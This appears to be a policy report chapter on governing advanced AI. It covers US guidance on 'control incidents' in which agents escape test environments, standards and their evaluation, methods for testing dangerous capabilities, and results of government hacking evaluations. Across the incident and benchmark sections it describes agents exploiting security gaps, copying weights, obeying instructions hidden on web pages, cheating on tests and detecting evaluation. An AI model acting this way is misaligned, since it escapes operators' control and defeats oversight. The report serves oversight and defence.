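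### When an agent escapes during testing

Guidance on AI incidents came faster. The AI Action Plan had called for adding AI to existing incident response plans, as Raunak and Cihon (2026) reminded a NIST workshop in May 2026 in *AI Incident Management*. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Rogue agents breached several companies over the summer, and by October NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) had issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Townsend (2026) reported on the guidance for the security trade press in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

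The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. It would be a control incident if an agent told to repair a program inside a sealed test environment found a password and used it to get into another company's server. If an engineer found the exposed password just before the agent would have reached it, that would be a near-miss. But if an attacker hid an instruction on a web page and the agent obeyed it, the agencies would not treat the agent's obedience as a control incident, because somebody did instruct it. The distinction matters for finding the cause, because the developer has to ask why the agent went beyond its task in the password case, and how an outsider managed to give it orders in the web-page case.

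The ten practices run from preparation through detection, response and recovery to reporting. Developers should give an agent access only to what its task requires and, where possible, run it on machines they discard afterwards. They should let it contact only approved network addresses and restrict any way it could copy its own model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). The agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their security. After an incident, developers should check and strengthen an agent's containment before restarting it. The last three practices are to work with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

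All ten practices are voluntary, including notifying the government. A developer has an obvious reason not to report an embarrassing incident that its victim hasn't noticed. The technical practices are more likely to spread, because an agent that escapes can damage its developer's own systems before anyone else's.

The agencies issued the guidance as version 1.0, without the months of drafts that the risk framework went through. That was probably the right choice in an emergency. The NSA's involvement is less worrying here than it was for the random-number generator, because anyone can judge whether a recommendation to limit an agent's network access makes sense. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to computer security incidents, so some of this advice may reach organizations that have never trained a model.

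### Government purchasing

A buyer can demand things that no law requires. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for the whole federal government and runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try and adopt AI systems. In March 2026 the center at NIST agreed to help GSA test the performance and security of models on that platform, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). GSA and the center will also produce tools for checking systems once they are in use. GSA added that other agencies would get guidelines and checklists so they can judge AI products themselves.

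If agencies stop buying models that do badly on the tests, the tests will matter to developers even though they are voluntary. The agreement doesn't bar such purchases. Neither body announced a pass mark, or anything like the certificate a company needs before it can sell encryption to the government. Purchasing also gives the government no leverage over a developer that doesn't want federal business.

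### Contracts and insurance

Private buyers can do the same. Microsoft, for instance, asks some suppliers of AI systems for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 standard on how an organization should manage its AI work. An auditor checks that the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and reviewed its own performance. The certificate is evidence about the company's management, but it doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

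Insurers have a more direct interest, because they pay when something goes wrong. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, offers insurance for AI agents together with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1, which draws on NIST's framework. In principle, an insurer could learn from claims which practices reduce losses and charge less to firms that follow them, but insurance for AI agents is too new to have produced the many claims this requires. Insurance also works badly for disasters where the damage could exceed what the insurer or the developer could pay.

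### State laws that give credit

A legislature can reward firms for following a voluntary standard without requiring them to follow it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain AI practices, such as building a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or encourage self-harm. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that a company can't fix. But the company has a defense if it found the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI supplement or another recognized framework.

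This gives the supplement legal value but creates two difficulties. NIST wrote it as advice, with no pass mark, so a court may have to decide what substantial compliance means. The Texas law also refers to the supplement's most recent version, so if the White House has NIST rewrite it, the terms of a defense in Texas change without a vote by the state legislature.

California relies on disclosure. Its 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they take account of national and international standards. A developer may choose not to follow a standard, but it must still publish its approach, and making false statements about that approach is illegal.

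### Harmonised standards in Europe

The European Union gives voluntary standards the most force. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards, which the European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities assume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A company can ignore the standard, but it then has to show by other means that its system complies, so most companies will surely follow the standard.

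The Commission asked for the AI standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committee missed that date, and its first draft for public comment, on quality management, came out only in October 2025. The next month the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. The committee's slow work thus gave a good argument to companies that wanted the law delayed, and some of those companies had employees on the committee. Standards are often late, so there is no need to suspect anyone of stalling. But a legislature that makes its law depend on a voluntary process gives the participants some control over when the law starts to apply.

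It also gives them more reason to fight over the wording, as Esposito and Zhang's model of benchmarks would predict. Grants for consumer groups and independent specialists are therefore most useful when a standard is about to gain legal effect.

### Finding out whether a standard works

Most standards bodies do not track a standard's impact once they have finished it, according to a NIST observation quoted in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024). NIST had approved that paper as a draft for public comment in its own AI series. The final version came out in January 2026 as a contractor's report, with a notice that it did not necessarily reflect NIST's views. It replaced the draft's discussion of measuring "bias" with a discussion of "systematic errors".

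Lane proposes tracing a standard through five stages. Inputs are mainly experts' time and existing research. Activities are the drafting, meetings and votes. The output is the published standard. Outcomes are what people then do differently, above all whether they adopt the standard. Goals are the ultimate benefits, such as faster innovation, lower costs and trustworthy AI systems. A standards body controls the first three stages and can usually document them, but the value lies in the outcomes and goals.

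Adoption is hard to observe. Lane suggests counting purchases, downloads and citations, surveying likely users, and checking whether companies' published material agrees with the standard. All of these measures can mislead. A company may download a standard and ignore it, or follow it only because its old practice already matched it.

To get from adoption to benefits, an evaluator needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Lane's running example is software that decides whether two records concern the same person. Suppose, with invented figures, that hospitals adopt a standard for such software and their wrong matches fall from 8 per thousand to 5. It is tempting to credit the standard with all 3. But if wrong matches also fell from 8 to 6 at hospitals that didn't adopt it, because everyone's software was improving, the standard's effect was probably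 about 1:

effect = (8 − 5) − (8 − 6) = 1 wrong match per thousand

Even this can go wrong, since hospitals that volunteer for a new standard may be the ones that were about to improve anyway. A randomized trial would avoid that problem but would be expensive. As a guide to cost, Lane mentions that a federal task force recommended $5 million a year for outside evaluation of the National AI Research Resource, or a little over 1 percent of the resource's proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years. That seems a reasonable price for finding out whether the rest of the spending was effective.

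Lane is careful about most of this, but at one point she asserts that consensus standards "inevitably increase innovation" when their future users help to write them. An evaluation is supposed to test that claim.

Much of the evidence about ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI terms, is missing. The inputs include the hours the experts gave and who employed them, but the employers hold most of that information. The activities and the output are on record as more than four years of work and one published standard. Adoption looks doubtful. Rao and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the ISO standards it assessed define "AI system" differently from the EU's AI Act, and evaluators still use the word "evaluation" in two senses.

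The standard's goals are even harder to test. Lane expects shared terms to reduce misunderstandings and so make innovation faster and cheaper. Testing that would require a measurement of misunderstandings from before the standard was published in July 2022, and it is doubtful that anyone made one. Comparing the industry before and after publication would not isolate the standard's effect, because ChatGPT changed the industry four months later. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had also published a definition of an AI system in 2019, and the EU's definition closely resembles the OECD's later revision. Without ISO's standard, many people would have used the OECD's definition, so the standard should be compared with that rather than with no definitions at all.

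Evaluators could still test inexpensively whether the standard's definitions help those who use them. They could give the definitions to only half of a group of mixed teams, then compare the number of mistakes in the specifications each half writes. This would not show whether many people use the definitions.

An evaluator could still collect a baseline for the October incident practices by asking developers now how long they take to notice that an agent has left its test environment, and could ask again in a year. Incident counts would be a worse measure. Developers who adopt the practices will watch their agents more closely and keep better records, so they will probably report more incidents at first, even if their agents escape less often.

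## How can a public body test a model for dangerous capabilities?

A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could help cause severe harm, such as aiding a biological or cyber attack. Testers can't have a model help with a real attack, so they measure something safer and then have to argue that the score is evidence about the real danger. That argument is often the weakest part of the test, so much of the work comes before testers ask the model any questions.

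### From a feared harm to a test

Suppose officials worry that a few people with no training in chemistry could use a model to make a poison. Asking whether the model is good at chemistry would be too vague. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, evaluators should specify the harmful outcome, the people who might cause it and the tools those people already have. They should also specify the obstacle the model would remove, and how much faster, easier or harder to detect the attack would become. If the main obstacle is buying the ingredients, it hardly matters how well the model explains how to use them.

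Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues ask for much the same in biology. They want a sound theory of how AI could increase the risk and a robust way to test that theory. Some of them work for the AI developers Mistral and Cohere, which benefit from a high standard of proof, but the demand is reasonable because even a flawless test is useless if it tests the wrong obstacle.

Evaluators then choose safe tasks to stand in for the dangerous one. They might ask for a plan to make a harmless compound that takes similar skills. For CHEMRISK, a benchmark described in *EAIRA* (2025), researchers worked with experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. They chose questions about two ordinary physical properties that matter in explosives. But predicting a compound's density is very different from building a bomb. Evaluators have to show that people or models who do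 well on the stand-in would also do well on the real task. Researchers call this *construct validity*, and many evaluators neglect it. According to NIST, many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid".

*Elicitation* is the attempt to get a model to perform as well as it can. A model capable of answering correctly may still score badly because it refused to answer or misinterpreted the instructions. Evaluators can reword the instructions, give the model tools, let it reason for longer or ask the developer for a version without safeguards. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance on automated evaluation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends recording whether the safeguards were on and how evaluators tried to get around them.

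Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If an evaluator tries fifty sets of instructions and reports the best score, that score will partly reflect luck. The international network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. An evaluator with 200 questions might use 4 to explore how the model behaves, 146 to improve the instructions and 50 for the final score. But a score of 50 percent on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so good elicitation needs a large supply of questions, which experts have to write.

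Evaluators should also give the model as many attempts as the attacker they have in mind could make. If a model solves a task in 10 percent of attempts, someone who can make ten independent attempts, and can tell when one works, has a 65 percent chance of success. A hacker can often try again immediately, but a person in a makeshift laboratory may run out of materials or never learn which step went wrong.

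A test score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists a score of 43.3 percent for human experts on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related chemistry, and all the leading models tested in mid-2025 did significantly better. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent. These results show that the models had a lot of relevant knowledge, but not that they could replace a chemist, whose work involves much more than answering multiple-choice questions. To learn how much a model would help an attacker, evaluators also need to know how well the same attacker would do with existing tools, such as a search engine.

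Before testing, evaluators should also write down what result would matter. The international network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document and review their planned experiments, and even a draft report, before they start work on the model. Otherwise a developer can easily find reasons to dismiss evidence of danger, and a worried official can find cause for alarm even in reassuring results. Technicians can estimate how much a model helps an attacker, but officials should decide how much help is too much.

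### Automated benchmarks

In an automated benchmark, a program asks a model a fixed set of questions and grades the answers, often with another language model's help. Once someone has written the questions, testing one more model costs little and takes hours or days. This makes benchmarks a good way to screen many models and choose which ones to test with more expensive methods.

NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI published in January 2026, is a guide to running automated benchmarks. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The practices include checking the test for bugs, estimating uncertainty and limiting claims to what the evidence supports. NIST acknowledged that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but thought they might be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money.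 NIST published a separate draft in August with a four-stage method for organizations that want to design their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

Comments on AI 800-2 closed on March 31. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argued that the draft paid too much attention to accuracy and too little to reliability. The researchers had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that an agent often got different results when given the same task under the same conditions. They want evaluators to run each task several times and report how much the results vary.

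Their advice is also useful for testing dangerous capabilities, though for a different reason. Two models could both score 70 percent on 100 hacking tasks, even if one always solves the same 70 and the other has a 70 percent chance of solving each task on any attempt. Given ten attempts at each task, the first would still solve 70, but the second would probably solve all 100. A business would find the second model harder to rely on, but an attacker who can keep trying would prefer it.

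The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to release transcripts, the full records of what a model did. The draft already lists this as an emerging practice. Transcripts let outsiders catch errors that don't show in a final score. But in a weapons test, the transcripts may contain the information the test is meant to keep from spreading, so only trusted reviewers should see them.

Benchmarks also mostly cover what a computer can grade. Checking a multiple-choice answer is much easier than judging whether a long experimental plan would work, so an evaluator in a hurry will tend to test recall. The model may also cheat, for instance by searching for the answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. Or it may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The international network recommends reading transcripts for signs of this, but warns that a model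 may detect the test without mentioning it.

Benchmarks become less informative as models improve, and the average score can hide which questions still matter. Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 questions right and its successor gets 90. If both answer the same 80 easy questions correctly, the newer model has doubled its score on the 20 hard ones, from 5 to 10. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks it analyzed no longer provided new information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more to real-world risk.

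### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

Suppose a model answers 200 chemistry questions several times and always gets the same 140 right. Its *benchmark accuracy*, or accuracy on those exact questions, is 70 percent, with no real uncertainty. But an attacker is unlikely to ask those exact questions. Officials want to know the model's *generalized accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on all the questions of that kind that someone might ask. The 200 questions are only a sample of these, and a different 200 might have produced a score of 66 or 75 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

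margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 6 percentage points

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. The model's generalized accuracy is therefore probably between 64 and 76 percent.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues formally define these two kinds of accuracy. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that evaluators often publish a single figure without making clear which accuracy they mean. This can matter because one model may be significantly better than another on a particular test when there isn't enough evidence that it is better on similar questions. Using the formula above for benchmark accuracy would overstate the uncertainty, because the formula includes uncertainty about questions that weren't on the test.

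Keller and colleagues' preferred method, the generalized linear mixed model, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers as well as the total. In a simple version, every AI model has an ability a, every question has a difficulty d, and

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73 percent if the model's ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88 percent if it is two units higher. A computer estimates the abilities and the spread of difficulties that best explain all the models' answers. Because the method separates the effect of a question's difficulty from that of a model's ability, it can often estimate generalized accuracy more precisely from the same data.

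It also helps evaluators examine the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings had little to do with how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. A weapons expert's guess about which questions would be hardest for a model could be equally poor. In another comparison, models averaged roughly 83 percent on both word problems about tables and logic problems, but their answers to any one logic problem were less consistent, so an attacker who can retry would gain more from extra attempts on the logic problems.

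The method requires more assumptions than a simple average, for example about how difficulties are distributed, though evaluators can check some of them. Neither approach can correct for missing questions. If all 200 questions concern planning but the real obstacle is handling equipment, the margin of error will not reflect that gap.

### DualChem

Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI, published the DualChem benchmark on October 28, 2026. Scale had developed it with CAISSI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. FedScoop reported that Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

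DualChem has 600 questions on subjects including designing molecules, making them and managing information. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier chemistry benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, according to Scale, whereas these are realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. For example, one question is about how to make a protein, and the same process could produce a useful material or a harmful one.

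Scale tested about 30 leading models. They generally got about 50 percent of the answers right, and the best got about 67 percent. With 600 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points. The best models are therefore clearly better than a typical one, but a gap of two or three points between models may be due to chance.

The models' judgment surprised Scale more. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Answering most of these questions isn't necessarily wrong, because most people who ask about chemistry are students or chemists. But a model that doesn't weigh risk against benefit will either help too many attackers or frustrate too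 many chemists.

Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. A benchmark score alone can't measure that. A model that gets two thirds of its answers right might help a novice a great deal, or not at all if a search engine finds the same answers. It might even hinder a novice who can't tell which third is wrong.

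Scale keeps the questions private, so outsiders have to trust its grading. Scale hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields, and Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49 percent of the company in 2025. CAISI should therefore have someone with no stake in either company check a sample of the questions and grades.

### Expert probing

Experts can also question a model for hours or days, following up on whatever looks worrying. A virologist might notice that a fluent answer leaves out a step that beginners get wrong, or that the model has solved a problem they thought required years of practice. Security specialists similarly try to break a model's safeguards, which is called red-teaming.

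One success can settle a question. If an expert gets a model to give dangerous instructions, the model can give them, and no statistics are necessary. Failure proves much less. Suppose a specialist makes 300 varied attempts to break a safeguard, and all of them fail. Even if those attempts were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate would be about 1 percent:

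upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of failed attempts = 3 ÷ 300 = 1 percent

An attacker whose software made 10,000 attempts could still succeed up to 100 times. Specialists don't choose their attempts at random. A good one concentrates on likely weaknesses, which makes a failure more reassuring than the formula implies, but a poor one may try 300 versions of the same idea, which makes it less reassuring.

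Experts can also overestimate how much a model helps a beginner, because they know what to ask and can spot its mistakes. Two experts may also disagree about an answer that nobody can safely test. Evaluators can reduce this problem by having several experts grade the same answers independently, but this multiplies the cost, and there may be very few qualified people to hire.

### Simulated computer networks

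Tests of hacking can come much closer to the real activity. Evaluators can build an isolated network of virtual computers that resembles a small company's, plant weaknesses in it and hide a file on one of the machines. An AI agent starts with access to one computer and tries to reach the file. Evaluators count how many stages of the attack it completes, and software can check whether it has obtained the file, so nobody has to judge whether the agent's plan sounds convincing.

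To succeed, the agent must carry out a long series of actions and recover from its mistakes, abilities that a test of knowledge wouldn't measure. The result also depends heavily on how long the evaluators let the agent work. The international network cites research by the British institute that found higher success rates on hacking tasks when evaluators gave models larger budgets. An agent's failure after an hour therefore doesn't show that it would fail with more time.

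A simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones because its designers plant weaknesses to be found, and often nobody is watching for intruders. Even a perfect score would show only that an AI agent can break into similar, poorly defended networks. Evaluators can make the test more realistic by adding security software and human defenders, but this is expensive.

Results from one network are also hard to generalize. Running an agent 20 times on the same network gives a fairly good estimate of its success rate there, but little information about how it would do on other networks. A public body would usually learn more by building 10 modest networks than by spending the same money on a single elaborate one, unless the danger depends on a long chain of steps that only the elaborate network can reproduce.

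The evaluator also has to contain the agent, because one that is good at breaking into networks may also be good at escaping the test network. Testers should follow the containment practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published for developers in October 2026.

### Controlled uplift studies

Uplift is the help a model gives people beyond their existing tools. To measure it, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups. Both groups attempt the same safe task with internet access, but only one can use the model. Graders score the work without knowing which group each person was in. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise similar, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the model.

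Comparing people who have a model with people who don't is the most direct way to find out whether the model helps them, and probably the most expensive. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, worked with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley on a study of biology novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Some tasks took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts with internet access on three of the four benchmarks that had scores for such experts.

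That is strong evidence of uplift on those tasks, but the ratio alone doesn't show how capable the novices became. Improvements from 5 to 21 percent and from 20 to 83 percent are both roughly fourfold. The participants also did all the work on a computer, so the study couldn't show whether they would succeed in a laboratory, where materials can spill, spoil or become contaminated.

AI models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping. The novices evidently didn't know how to use the models well, so more practiced users might gain more from them. An uplift study can therefore underestimate the danger, so a benchmark score for the model on its own is also useful.

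*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sorts the other problems that can arise in such a trial, using a framework from older fields that use randomized trials. A study needs enough data to detect an effect, a fair comparison between the groups, a task that measures the right skill, and participants and conditions that resemble those of concern. Kelly and colleagues add that others should be able to verify and repeat the work.

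A fair comparison is getting harder to arrange because so many people use AI. Suppose 20 percent of people succeed without a model and 35 percent succeed with one. If a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses an equally good chatbot, 23 percent of that group will succeed, and the measured gain will fall from 15 points to 12. Researchers can supervise participants or block websites, but search engines now often display AI-written answers.

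In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on these studies and found methodological problems at every stage. The remedies they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks, so that each team doesn't invent its own, and testing systems with numbered versions. Versions matter because a developer may update a model halfway through a study, so that the first and last participants use different models.

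NIST's draft SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, should help evaluators settle on common methods. NIST is accepting comments on it until February 22, 2027. The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence", the term that Executive Order 14434 requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", as NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. The draft is therefore not limited to machines more intelligent than people.

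Until NIST publishes a final version, two evaluators can both report "uplift" after using quite different comparison groups, time limits and measures of success. A common method would also help researchers study benefits such as workforce and productivity uplift, which NIST said in March 2026 it wanted to help people measure.

### How many people does a study need?

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people attempt a safe laboratory-planning task with only the internet and 20 succeed. Another 100 can also use a model, and 35 of them succeed. The measured gain is 15 percentage points. Its 95 percent interval is

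gain ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n₀)

where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without the model, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in each group. Putting in the figures gives

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100) = 0.15 ± 0.12

The interval runs from about 3 to 27 points. The study is good evidence that the model helps, but the help could be slight or very large.

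If there had been only 40 people in each group, with 8 and 14 successes, the gain would still be 15 points, but the interval would run from about −4 to 34. The model might not help at all, or it might nearly triple the success rate. A developer could still truthfully announce that the study had found "no statistically significant uplift", and many readers would take that to mean the model was safe.

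The table shows how larger groups would help. It assumes true success rates of 20 and 35 percent and a cost, also invented, of $2,000 per participant for pay, supervision and grading. The third column gives the chance that a study's interval would be entirely above zero.

| People per group | 95% interval if the measured gain is 15 points | Chance of detecting the gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −4 to 34 | 33% | $160,000 |
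| 100 | 3 to 27 | 67% | $400,000 |
| 200 | 6 to 24 | 93% | $800,000 |
| 400 | 9 to 21 | More than 99% | $1,600,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the group size. A funder with $160,000 would therefore do better to contribute to someone else's study than to run its own small one. Five national institutes that each recruited 40 people per group could pool their results to get 200 per group, if they used the same tasks, model and rules. This is a practical reason to fund common methods and international cooperation.

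How large a study must be also depends on what result would matter. If officials had planned in advance to act on a gain of more than 10 points, even the study with 400 people per group would leave them unsure, because its interval includes 9. They would need about 600 people per group for an interval entirely above 10. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a smaller increase, from 20 to 25 percent, researchers would need about 1,100 people per group. At $2,000 per person, that would cost $4.4 million, more than two fifths of the $10 million that Congress allowed CAISI for fiscal 2026.

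A public body could not afford to run an uplift study on every model, but it could screen models with cheap benchmarks and save uplift studies for those that do much better than their predecessors on the relevant tasks. A study that takes a year to organize may finish after the model has been replaced, so the body could also keep a list of willing participants and a stock of approved tasks. Irregular grants are poorly suited to funding this preparation.

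Even a large study of one step in an attack can't show how much a model raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, all of which must succeed, and a model raises the chance of success at each from 20 to 35 percent. The overall chance rises from about 0.03 percent to 0.5 percent, which is still very low for any one attacker but about 16 times as high as before. If the model helps with only one step, the overall chance is just 1.75 times as high. To judge which of these situations they face, officials have to go back to their account of how the attack would work.

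### Which steps need a government?

Classified knowledge matters most when evaluators design a test and when they assess the results. Intelligence agencies may know the step at which earlier weapons programs failed, and defense laboratories may know which published methods don't work. Evaluators need that information to choose which obstacle to test, and later to grade some answers and judge how large an improvement would be dangerous.

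Some tests also need secure facilities, because expert-written answers to weapons questions would be useful to an attacker, as would a capable model without its safeguards. A laboratory may need to check that a safe substitute task requires the same skills as the real one, and very few places outside government can lawfully work with the most dangerous materials.

Developers also have secrets, and may not want to hand over a model for testing. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for analyzing data without the owner having to hand it over. NIST wants to use the software for evaluations that meet the security requirements of both the developer and the owner of the test data. This could let a government keep its questions secret and a company keep its model secret, although both would have to trust the software.

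Much of the remaining work doesn't need a government. Universities can run uplift studies on harmless tasks, companies can build simulated networks, and any statistician can calculate the intervals. DualChem is an example of how to divide the work. The government contributed its knowledge of the risks, and Scale contributed its experience in building tests.

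## What have government tests found, and did anyone act on them?

Government testers have published their firmest results on hacking, where they can watch a model succeed or fail. In biology and chemistry they rely more on questions and written plans. The British institute has published results in all three fields, while much of the American center's published work on particular models since 2025 concerns Chinese ones.

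### Hacking

One of the joint British and American tests that NIST lists, from December 2024, covered o1, an OpenAI model that reasoned through a problem before answering. Each institute ran its own tests of hacking, biology and software development. In the American hacking test, o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best comparison model. o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them had solved.

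In total, o1 solved 18 challenges, including all 14 that its closest rival solved. If the two models had been equally good, there would still have been a one in eight chance that the same model solved all four challenges on which they differed, so this was weak evidence that o1 was better at hacking. The testers had little time and called their findings preliminary, and more work on instructions and tools might have raised the scores. The challenges were public, so anyone could repeat the test, but o1 might also have seen the solutions in training.

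AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests on more than 30 leading systems. AISI usually gave each model ten attempts at a task, and it sorted hacking tasks by the experience a person would need. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9 percent of apprentice-level tasks, while the best models two years later completed 50 percent. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

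AISI also measured the length of these tasks by asking experts how long each would take a skilled person. In early 2023 models could manage tasks of less than ten minutes, and by mid-2025 tasks of over an hour. AISI estimated that the length was doubling roughly every eight months. Since the times are experts' guesses, the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

A stronger effort would have raised the scores. When AISI spent two weeks improving one model's tools and instructions, the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup could also match an older setup's results with about 13 percent as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, partly because it often can't retrain them. Outsiders can't repeat most of this work because AISI doesn't name the models in its charts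 and withholds the details of its riskiest tasks, though it has released software for building hacking tests.

In that report, models still did badly on a simulated network that required a long chain of actions. They increasingly completed the easiest of its first three stages but rarely the other two. This was out of date within months, because in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-stage attack on a small and weakly defended company network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that the model did better when AISI gave it more computing power, so the published score was probably not its limit.

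OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview. On AISI's hardest set of separate hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to Digital Today. That gap is probably too small to rank them. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve one task, which involved working out how a program functioned without its source code. AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours.

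### Zero Energy

The Last Ones had weaknesses that its designers had planted, so AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a network with no planted weaknesses that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defenses. These include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that looks for attacks on each machine, and a separate workstation for administrators. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, calls it the institute's hardest network to date.

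Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. AISI told the model to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the chief administrator's password, and gave it no further help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every one.

AISI's technical report, quoted at length in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), describes models that formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on any of its earlier networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the fastest run took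 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Given that record, its true success rate on this network is very probably above 78 percent.

How the models would do on other networks is much less certain. The designers had intended them to break into the outer machines before reaching the protected ones, but a mistake in the setup of Zero Energy's router let them skip that step by disguising their connections as internal. AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards login secrets, because they didn't work well on simulated computers. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

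The absence of defenders probably matters more. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. A model that experiments on a network for 15 hours may leave many traces, and a competent team might have disconnected it in the first hour. But many companies have no such team on duty at night, and real companies have old software and careless employees, which Zero Energy did not. Zorz adds that better tools, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

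*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private tester Irregular, reports a less dramatic improvement between two of the same models on challenges using real software and hardware. On the hard challenges, success rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and on the easy ones from 14 to 63 percent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. These gains are large, but on Zero Energy the models went from never succeeding to always succeeding. Zero Energy gives no credit for partial progress, so a model that nearly finishes scores the same as one that gets nowhere, and a steady improvement can look like a sudden jump.

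Irregular's agreement on the direction of change is useful because few outsiders could repeat AISI's test. They would need a copy of the network and versions of the models without their hacking safeguards, which OpenAI doesn't offer to the public. AISI plans to test other companies' models. Until it does, this test gives no basis for concluding that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than their rivals.

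### Biology and chemistry

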